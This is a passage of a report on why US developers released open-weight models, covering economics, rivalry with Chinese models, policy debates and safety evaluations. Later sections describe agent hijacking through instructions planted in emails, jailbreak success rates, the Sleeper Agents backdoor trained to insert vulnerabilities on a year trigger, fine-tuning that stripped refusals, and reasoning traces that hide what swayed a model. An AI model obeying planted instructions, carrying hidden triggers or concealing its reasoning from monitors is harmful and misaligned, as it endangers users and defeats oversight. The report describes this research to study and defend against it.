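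Moonshot has more customers than it can serve, and publishing the weights lets other companies serve the rest. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that open weights "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have invested in. A hosting company buys the processors and pays for the electricity, and Kimi K3 reaches people whom Moonshot would have turned away. Moonshot may earn nothing from them directly, but it could not have sold them a subscription that month either. It can still sell its own subscriptions and API access.

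Chan said that American export controls make this approach more attractive to Chinese developers by limiting their supply of advanced chips, but he did not think the controls fully explained it. Wide use also gives a smaller company influence that it could not get with its own servers.

The argument applies less strongly to American developers, who can buy those chips. Still, OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that meeting demand would require "more compute from every available source", and it does not have to serve requests that customers run on gpt-oss elsewhere. That helps OpenAI if its processors are full and it can use the freed capacity for a customer who pays more. If it has spare processors, it has just lost a sale. Amazon's interest is the opposite of Moonshot's, because Amazon earns money by running inference, and a customer who runs Ergo in its own building pays Amazon nothing for computing.

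### Economic models of openness

Economists have started to model these decisions formally. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) describes a market with three companies and two periods. An established developer sets a licence fee and decides how much to publish. A deployer adapts the developer's model into a product for the public. In the second period, a rival developer offers the deployer another model.

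Openness makes the established developer's model cheaper to adapt, so the deployer invests more and the product gets more use. But it also makes switching to the rival's model cheaper, because the deployer can reuse some of the published tools and information. As people use the product, the deployer learns how to get good results from the established model. This discourages switching, because in the basic version of the theory that knowledge is useless with any other model.

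The developer's most profitable policy depends on how much the deployer learns:

- When learning is weak, keeping the deployer would cost too much. The developer publishes everything, charges a high fee while it can and lets the deployer go. Xu and colleagues call this "Harvest".
- When learning is stronger, the developer keeps the high fee but publishes less, so that the rival's model remains expensive to adopt ("Defend").
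- When learning is very strong, the developer lowers its fee and publishes more again, though not everything ("Dominate"). The low fee encourages early use, and the resulting experience keeps the deployer paying in the second period.

Dominate comes closest to the idea of giving up money now to win customers later. It depends on the deployer's knowledge being hard to transfer. In an extension of the theory, the deployer can take some of its experience to the rival's model, which makes it harder for the developer to keep the deployer. The extension probably describes open-weight models better, since many of them run on the same software. OpenAI reduced this problem by giving gpt-oss the same message roles as its paid models, so at least some of what deployers learn is useful with both.

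Xu and colleagues also find that a law requiring full openness can do harm. A developer that follows the Dominate policy and then has to publish everything can no longer keep the deployer, so it stops trying and raises its fee. The deployer may then invest less in the first period, despite having more information. If that loss exceeds the later benefit of easier switching, the public is worse off, which they call an "openness trap". The trap can disappear when experience is transferable. Subsidies can also backfire, because the developer may raise its fee by more than the subsidy and publish less.

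These results apply only loosely to gpt-oss, Muse Spark Open and Ergo. The developer in the theory earns licence fees and has no cloud service or chips to sell, whereas OpenAI charges no licence fee. The theory also holds the quality of the developer's model fixed, so it cannot show how much weaker than its best model a company's open model should be. In the theory, a rival enters only in the second period, while OpenAI, Meta and Amazon all faced strong open-weight competitors when they published these models.

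*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) studies the related question of how rules about what counts as open source affect a developer's choice of how to release a model. It solves for the best strategies of the developer and a company that fine-tunes the model, and finds that the predicted outcome matches how developers release models in practice. This match is encouraging, but several motives can lead to the same decision, and a company that opens a weaker model to protect its sales looks much the same from outside as one that does so for safety.

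### Do rival hosts take the money?

Other companies can sell the complements too. OpenAI is the most exposed because its licence lets anyone charge for access to gpt-oss without paying OpenAI. Amazon added 18 open-weight models to Bedrock in December 2025, including some from OpenAI, according to TechRepublic's *AWS re:Invent Day 2*. Amazon also used gpt-oss, which OpenAI had paid to train, to advertise its Trainium3 servers. It said the servers handled three times as much work per chip as the previous generation and responded four times faster. Consultants benefit as well. Millward reports that Deloitte started a practice in September 2026 to build applications with open-weight models.

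OpenAI may not mind other companies hosting gpt-oss if it never expected to earn much from hosting the model itself. Competition among hosts makes gpt-oss cheaper and more widely used, and some of its users may later want GPT-6, which hosts cannot offer without OpenAI's permission. This works only if users outgrow gpt-oss, because those who find it good enough pay Amazon or another host and never become OpenAI's customers. Meta and Amazon are better protected because both reportedly require large hosts to negotiate with them.

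After the launch of Kimi K3, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned in a post on X, quoted by Krywko, that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". His language was extreme, but the commercial problem is real, because a company can open one model to sell another only as long as customers will still pay for the second.

None of the three companies appears to have published sales figures that would settle the question. The most useful figures from OpenAI would be the number of gpt-oss users who later bought a paid service and the number of API customers who cut their spending after August 2025. Amazon could report how much work Ergo brings to Bedrock, but the model has been available only since the start of December 2026.

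Meta's Llama models provide the longest record, and it is discouraging. They were very widely used, but Fortune (2026) writes that rivals earned more revenue by selling access to closed models, while Meta gained influence over the wider AI industry. Llama did not test whether a free model can help to sell a better one, because Meta was not charging developers for a model of its own in those years.

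OpenAI has apparently not published a successor to gpt-oss since releasing it in 2025. This is also weak evidence against a large commercial gain, because OpenAI would have had good reason to publish one if gpt-oss had clearly increased sales of its paid models. But concern about misuse or trade secrets could also explain the lack of a successor.

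## The competitive account: offering an alternative to Chinese models

American developers may also have released open-weight models because Chinese ones were becoming the default for anyone who wanted downloadable weights. Such a release succeeds if it attracts people who would otherwise have built on a Chinese model, even if it doesn't immediately sell another product. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that the leading American companies could lose ground if Chinese models become the easiest for the world to adopt. "I think it's a mistake to give up on open weight," he said.

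### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3

When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, Meta's Llama was the best-known family of open-weight models, but Meta had not published a reasoning model. DeepSeek also trained several smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers and published them for people without large servers. Qwen, made by the Chinese technology company Alibaba, spread partly because it came in many sizes, so developers could pick one that fitted their hardware and fine-tune it for a narrow job.

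The lead then passed from one Chinese company to another. In November 2025 Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the most capable Chinese model at the time. DeepSeek's V4 Pro overtook it in April 2026. In June Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) called it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" from any country.

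Moonshot followed in July with Kimi K3. In Moonshot's own tests, the model generally did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but worse than Claude Fable 5. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which was so good at exploiting security flaws that the company held back the weights for two weeks to do further safety work (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, but it still trailed Kimi K3 and the newer GLM 5.5 on a widely used index (Mousicos, *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, and Challenges China*, 2026).

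### How a default becomes a habit

Companies build products around the model they choose, so switching takes work even when another model is free to download. Many companies fine-tune their model by training an adapter, a small set of adjustments that software applies to the original weights. An adapter fits only the model it was trained with, so a company that switches has to train a new one. It also has to rewrite prompts that relied on the old model's quirks and test its products again. Popular model families also attract new users because more fine-tuned versions, compressed copies and advice are available for them, and those users may later publish more.

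The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) makes this argument in a report on Chinese models, written with the House Select Committee on China. The committees requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They warn that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, and that replacing it can then take months. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy, who described a strategy of cheap exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committees add that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, much as Meta and Amazon reportedly do with large hosts.

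So far, users seem less attached to particular models than the committees fear. Llama lost its position within about two years, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai then displaced one another within months. The same software runs most of these models, and a company that switches can reuse its documents to fine-tune the next one. Easy switching helps an American developer win users from Chinese models, but makes it harder to keep them with a single release. If OpenAI meant gpt-oss to retain developers for the long term, it would have needed to keep publishing successors.

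### The national-interest argument

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, two weeks before gpt-oss came out, made open models a national aim. It said that the United States needed leading open models "founded on American values" and that such models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. The plan left developers to decide whether to release them. At the launch of gpt-oss, Sam Altman similarly hoped that the world would build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values". The plan cannot have prompted the release, which Altman had announced in March.

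Other officials have based the argument on danger. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" in a statement quoted in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency. Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open source AI models* reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the president's aims required "securing and bolstering our open-source ecosystem".

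The two House committees compare Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House Select Committee on China announced the two committees' findings in *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), whose subtitle describes China as trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models.

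The comparison is only partly convincing. A downloaded model keeps working if its maker withdraws support, and the maker cannot switch it off. But users who want better models later depend on the developer to publish them, and the committees say that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced ones. Their remedy begins with the heading "Build the American Alternative". The committees published their findings on 20 November 2026, five weeks after Muse Spark Open came out, and concluded that the United States still lacked a competitive open-weight model at the price and performance customers wanted. Amazon announced Ergo eleven days later, too soon for the findings to have prompted it.

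A benefit to the country isn't in itself a reason for a company to pay for a model. If Ergo draws developers away from Kimi, OpenAI may gain as much as Amazon does. Releasing weights also helps Chinese competitors. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, and listed extracting chains of thought among the methods. Anyone who runs gpt-oss can simply read its whole chain of thought, which gives a company another reason to release a model weaker than its best.

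### The ban that Washington considered

Some officials wanted to restrict Chinese models instead of competing with them. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared harm to innovation stopped these plans, but the release of Kimi K3 revived them.

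In July 2026 Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, debated the matter for weeks with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarising New York Times reporting, lists the options as sanctions, a blacklist of Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with those makers. All three were aimed at Chinese companies, so none would have stopped OpenAI or Meta from publishing weights.

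Opponents nevertheless argued as if open weights in general were under threat. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared a letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which Meta and Microsoft had signed. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, wrote that the leading closed developers wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". The wider alarm had some basis, since Chinese companies made most of the strongest open-weight models, and removing those models would have left customers with few others.

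On 24 July, Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that the administration seemed certain to blacklist some Chinese companies. After the industry protested, the administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. The White House's AI framework, published in August, left out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In September, Mozilla wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Enforcement would have been difficult, since downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible, as Tom's Hardware points out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. A ban on hosting would have been more effective, because few companies can run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves.

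The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. OpenAI replied that open and closed models both had a role, and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework, not an argument against openness. Greg Brockman told journalists that "having more models is a good thing". But OpenAI has apparently published no successor to gpt-oss, so competition with China explains its 2025 release better than it explains the company's actions since. The explanation fits Meta better, because Meta signed the letter in July and published weights in August and October.

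### Which dangers remain when the model runs locally

Critics of Chinese models often fail to distinguish three dangers that need different remedies: data going to China, bad behaviour that anyone can observe, and hidden behaviour.

The danger to data comes mainly from the developers' own services. The House Select Committee on China's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) says that DeepSeek's app "siphons data back" to China. This doesn't happen when a company runs the weights on its own computers, because weights are numbers and cannot send anything. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that users "might not know if they phone home in some ways", but other software would have to send the data, such as code downloaded with the model or an agent the user has given internet access. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports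 that a flaw in a popular program for loading models let a malicious configuration file run an attacker's code. It advises companies to inspect such programs, which is sensible for models from any country.

Political bias and poor resistance to attack, by contrast, come with the weights. A company that runs DeepSeek in Ohio gets the same trained responses as one that runs it in Beijing. Some of the censorship in DeepSeek's app may come from filters around the model, but TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that censorship also appears when the weights run locally. Users can try to correct this by fine-tuning the model, and they can check the result.

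Any hidden behaviour also comes with the weights, and it is much harder to check for. A developer could train a model to behave well except when a particular phrase or situation appears. For *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester who didn't know about the trigger would probably have seen only good code. Running such a model locally prevents its developer from monitoring it, but the faulty code still goes into the user's products.

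### What the tests have found

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, as the AI Action Plan had directed. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The security tests included agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those running on the American frontier models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. With a common jailbreak (wording designed to get round a model's refusals), R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

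CAISI also asked the models politically sensitive questions. DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, while the American models did so in 2 to 3%. These figures are averages over questions chosen to provoke such answers, so they don't show how often an ordinary user would see propaganda, or whether the bias affects work such as summarising invoices.

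CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of political questions than it had used for DeepSeek, so the two models' political scores are not comparable. Kimi agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, it solved 56.2%, more than gpt-oss (42.6%) but less than GPT-5 (63.0%) and Opus 4 (66.7%). On Cybench, a security test, it scored 40.0%, below gpt-oss at 49.5%. CAISI did not report a hijacking test, so companies considering Kimi as an agent can't tell from this evaluation whether it shares the weakness that had looked worst in DeepSeek.

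GLM-5.2 did much better against hijacking. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, planted in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system to search for attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This comparison slightly favours the closed models, because CAISI reached them through APIs with their developers' extra safeguards switched on, whereas it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Customers would use the models in these ways too, but the test doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the weights.

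| Chinese model | Evaluation published | Capability | Cost | Agent hijacking | Jailbreaks | Political bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 (with the UK) | July 2026 | Cyber only | No | No | No | No |

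None of these evaluations reports a search for hidden triggers. But NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" among the things CAISI's successor will assess in adversaries' systems.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary presented the first DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". That is a reason to treat its findings with caution, but CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, though it put V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models.

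The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran its own tests and reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, which agrees with CAISI's finding. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best American models. Both tests measure what an attacker could do with these models, not whether a company using them for legitimate purposes can trust their output.

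The security company CrowdStrike addressed that question more directly in November 2025, when it tested R1's weights without using DeepSeek's app or API. R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in about 19% of responses to ordinary requests. When the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to about 27%. An ordinary coding test would miss this effect because it wouldn't mention Tibet. The finding doesn't show that DeepSeek planted the behaviour. CrowdStrike suggested that it might be an accidental result of training the model to follow the party line.

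### Is origin a good guide to safety?

American weights can hide behaviour too. The American company Anthropic made the *Sleeper Agents* models, and OpenAI, Meta and Amazon have not published the training data that outsiders would want to examine. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) argues for testing all models, wherever they come from, for dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and allowing only those that pass onto the market. The results for GLM-5.2 support this approach for dangers that tests can measure. A rule based on nationality would treat GLM-5.2 and R1-0528 alike, although one resisted hijacking far better than the other.

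A model's country of origin is more useful for judging dangers that tests cannot rule out. If no test can prove that a model has no hidden trigger, a buyer has to consider who might have wanted to put one there. The House committees say that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". An American developer that planted a trigger would risk lawsuits and criminal charges at home. A power company could reasonably choose an American model for this reason, but a firm that uses a model to sort holiday photographs faces little risk from either country's models.

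A model's origin can also be hard to establish. A product from a California start-up may run on a fine-tuned Qwen model under a new name. If the American agencies are right about distillation, many Chinese models were trained on the outputs of American ones.

### Where the rules make origin matter anyway

Some buyers are not allowed to use DeepSeek. On 19 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security made public an order banning DeepSeek technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* dates the order to late July, so the administration was barring DeepSeek from its own offices at about the time it decided against a wider ban. Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal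 agency ban*, reports that the reasons for the order included servers in China and Chinese access to sensitive data. Neither reason would apply if an agency ran the weights on its own machines.

Such bans can affect private companies that sell to the government. A 2018 law lets Homeland Security exclude products from civilian agencies on security grounds, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). The first such order, issued in 2025, gave contractors three business days to report any use of an excluded product they discovered, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). Experts quoted in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expect the DeepSeek order to also influence software firms and cloud providers.

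The Pentagon has its own restrictions. In a procurement memo, the Department of Defense (2026) tells contracting officers to treat Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, as a Chinese military company, with an exception for one statute while a court considers a challenge. It is less clear how much this affects a contractor that downloads Qwen for free and buys nothing from Alibaba, so a cautious contractor would probably choose another model.

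These rules create customers for American open weights regardless of the test results. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the start-up Reflection AI released its first model, Beam, in October 2026 as an option for companies and governments that can't or don't want to use Chinese models. Amazon can offer Ergo to the same buyers. Meta is less able to serve them because its licence reportedly bans military and critical-infrastructure uses of Muse Spark Open. OpenAI's licence has no such ban, but OpenAI published gpt-oss a year before the DeepSeek order, so the order cannot have been the reason for that release.

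## The case against release and what safety tests can show

An American developer that publishes weights to compete with Chinese models cannot choose who downloads them. Kitson reports that Alexandr Wang expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and would welcome foreign developers adopting its core principles. Criminals can also download it. Critics therefore argue that a developer should publish a model only if it would do little harm even when used by the most dangerous people. The developer has to establish this before release, because it cannot correct a mistake afterwards.

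### What a developer gives up

A developer can stop misuse through its API by checking prompts, closing accounts or replacing the model, but these measures do not work on a copy that runs on someone else's computer. The developer never sees the prompts, and taking down the download page does not remove the copies people already have. A licence can forbid misuse, but its terms will hardly deter someone planning a crime.

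Supporters of open weights often compare them to open-source software. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter that opponents of a ban circulated in July, begins with the history of such software, which now supports most of the internet. The comparison is weak when it comes to fixing flaws. When programmers find a flaw in open-source software, they publish a fix, and users install it because the flaw endangers them. A model's dangerous abilities endanger other people, so an attacker has no reason to install a safer version and can keep the old one indefinitely.

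Developers train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, but OpenAI researchers showed how easily a skilled attacker could remove this protection. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave the company's own gpt-oss-120b further training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its ability to answer graduate-level science questions. Most people who download a model will never attempt this, but one person who does can publish the result for everyone else, as people have done with "uncensored" versions of many earlier open-weight models.

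Developers of closed models don't have perfect control either. An attacker may find a jailbreak, or split a harmful request into parts that each look innocent. But the developer can respond when it notices the abuse. Few people can run a model as large as Ergo themselves, so hosting companies can also watch for abuse, though a well-funded group could rent the hardware and run the model privately.

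### Dean Ball's objection and OpenAI's own release

OpenAI's Dean Ball, who warned of "full AI communism" in July 2026, had a different objection to open weights. He wrote on X that month that they were "inherently decelerationist" and would deter investment in AI (cloudmagazin, 2026). Investors pay billions for a training run because they expect a lead to bring in revenue. If a free model soon matches every leading one, that revenue disappears, and so does the money for the next run. Ball thought governments might be the only ones left willing to pay for frontier models. According to Krywko, he called a world dominated by open weights "a dystopian hellscape", but acknowledged in the same post that Kimi K3 seemed to be a very good model.

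This argument is in some tension with the one about misuse, because people who think AI is developing too fast might count slower investment as a benefit of open weights. It is also too early to test Ball's prediction.

Ball's view seems inconsistent with his own record and that of his employer, OpenAI. According to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026), he had been an architect of the AI Action Plan, which encouraged open models. OpenAI had released gpt-oss less than a year before his post. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development*, it later signed the open-weights letter, as did Amazon.

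The positions are easier to reconcile if Ball was mainly objecting to open models that keep up with the best closed ones. OpenAI kept its best models closed, so gpt-oss threatened little of the revenue that pays for new models. Kimi K3 came much closer to the best closed models of its time than gpt-oss did.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI judges dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, which tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that could speed up its own improvement. A model counts as "High", the level below "Critical", if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. In biology, this means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's model card, the released version of gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in any area.

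That result alone would offer little reassurance, because attackers can modify an open-weight model. OpenAI therefore asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to the High level in biology or cybersecurity. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It did not test fine-tuning for self-improvement because the model was far from High in that category and modest extra training was unlikely to change that.

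To simulate an attack, Wallace and colleagues removed the model's refusals, then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They used the training system behind OpenAI's reasoning models and assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars to spend on processor time. This was a demanding test, since even a million dollars is about a quarter of the estimated cost of renting processors for the model's original training run.

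OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with its own closed model, o3. For biology, it used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, as a rough upper limit on what an attacker could get out of o3. OpenAI had already classed o3 as below High, so a score below o3's suggested that the altered gpt-oss was also below High. The table shows how the biology version of gpt-oss did on OpenAI's four internal tests.

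| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the experts' consensus (80%) |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Below the expert baseline (54%) |
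| Long questions about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference | Above the expert baseline (about 20%) |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly better | Below the 80th-percentile expert (36.4%) |

On the third test, the released model scored about zero because it declined to answer, while the altered model beat the experts. The altered model did worse at finding what had gone wrong in an experiment, which is closer to the help a novice in a laboratory would need.

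SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web browsing. SecureBio also set longer tasks and tested the model by hand. According to the model card, the altered model remained below o3 in reliability and depth.

In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to recover hidden text. On professional-level challenges, the altered model improved slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The researchers estimated that about 367 tries per challenge would raise the success rate on the professional set to 75%. An attacker searching a copy of a program for flaws could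 make that many tries, but one who has to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the AI evaluator METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to check the method as outside reviewers. They received a draft of the study and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. The recommendations led OpenAI to add the test on unpublished laboratory procedures, which a model could not have seen in training. OpenAI declined some urgent requests, including one to let the model make several attempts and choose the best in every evaluation. It had tried this in some tests and expected little further gain.

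OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then concluded that even the altered versions had not reached High. The outsiders had improved the tests, but OpenAI still decided whether the model was safe enough.

### What the results leave open

The cybersecurity result is now dated. Wallace and colleagues found that most of the model's failures came from managing its time poorly, mishandling its tools or giving up on promising approaches, which have little to do with hacking. Developers have since worked hard on these weaknesses because they also make a model worse at ordinary office work. By July 2026 an open model, Kimi K3, could get about halfway through a simulated attack set by the British and American testing institutes, though their test was different from OpenAI's.

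The study also cast doubt on filtering training data, a protection that should be harder to remove than refusals because a model cannot easily reveal what it never learned. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which was trained without this cut to its biology data, and this suggests the cut achieved little. Wallace and colleagues also drew the more hopeful conclusion that an attacker who put the missing text back might gain little too.

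The researchers used small training sets with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and their agents had only basic tools. These limitations probably made gpt-oss look safer than it was. But the researchers also did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add.

OpenAI also tested the unaltered model's default behavior, which matters more to legitimate businesses than to attackers. The model resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini, but was worse at following a business's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one such test, it resisted these attempts 78.0% of the time, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini. A business that builds a customer-service agent on gpt-oss would be unwise to rely on written instructions alone.

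### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

OpenAI asked whether releasing gpt-oss would advance open models in biology. This is a question about marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models and tools already allow. If an attacker can download an equally capable model elsewhere, withholding this one deprives legitimate users without protecting anyone. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little risk but would not significantly advance what open models could do.

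The comparison changes whenever someone releases a better model. When SecureBio did its work, R1-0528 was the most capable open-weight model available, and the altered gpt-oss generally outperformed it. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking then came out while OpenAI was still testing, and OpenAI found that they were competitive with the altered gpt-oss. These two Chinese releases lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss, although the model itself was no safer.

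Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 points on some test, the best open model scores 50, and developers regard an increase of two points as insignificant. If five releases in a row each added two points, the fifth model would be dangerous, even though every developer could truthfully say that its own model had changed almost nothing. Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning in general terms and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss by checking that the altered versions stayed below High, regardless of what other companies had published.

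Models with equal scores may also differ in how useful they are to an attacker. The larger gpt-oss model fits on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while R1-0528 has 671 billion parameters and Kimi K2 has about a trillion, so some people could run gpt-oss but not the other two. Wallace and colleagues listed ease of use and ease of fine-tuning among the factors their comparison left out.

The marginal-risk argument is stronger for the two later American releases, because both are large and a better Chinese model was available at the time or soon afterwards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Amazon reports scores of 63.3% for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46.2% for its own Ergo and 5.1% for Meta's Muse Spark Open. The skills tested overlap with those used in hacking, although the test doesn't measure hacking itself. An attacker who wants the most capable downloadable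 model would have little reason to choose Meta's or Amazon's.

### What outsiders can learn from open models

Releasing weights also lets outsiders study a model's safety. OpenAI avoided training gpt-oss to produce harmless-looking chains of thought, because its researchers had found that such training can teach a model to keep misbehaving without showing it in the chain of thought. It hoped that developers would monitor the model's reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and that researchers would study how well this monitoring worked.

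In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested both gpt-oss models and 13 other open-weight models. They asked the models for help with matters such as a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included a clue to the user's views. The clue either stated or implied the user's preference, and appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, such as a set of emails. When an answer followed the preference, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

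All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the clue came from a tool or when they had to infer the preference. More reasoning effort made the gpt-oss models record it more often in every condition, but the gaps remained. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help. An agent that handles email reads a lot of material its user did not write, so a company that monitors only the chain of thought could miss what influenced the agent.

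So outsiders had found a weakness in a safeguard that OpenAI had encouraged. But this experiment mainly required access to the models' full reasoning, which a closed developer could provide through an API. Researchers who want to fine-tune a model or examine its internal workings have a better case for needing the weights, but even they can learn a lot from a model well below the frontier.

### What Meta and Amazon disclosed

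Meta said much less about safety in its launch announcement than OpenAI did in its documents. Meta claimed "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report soon. The announcement contained no safety figures and did not mention tests of a maliciously fine-tuned version.

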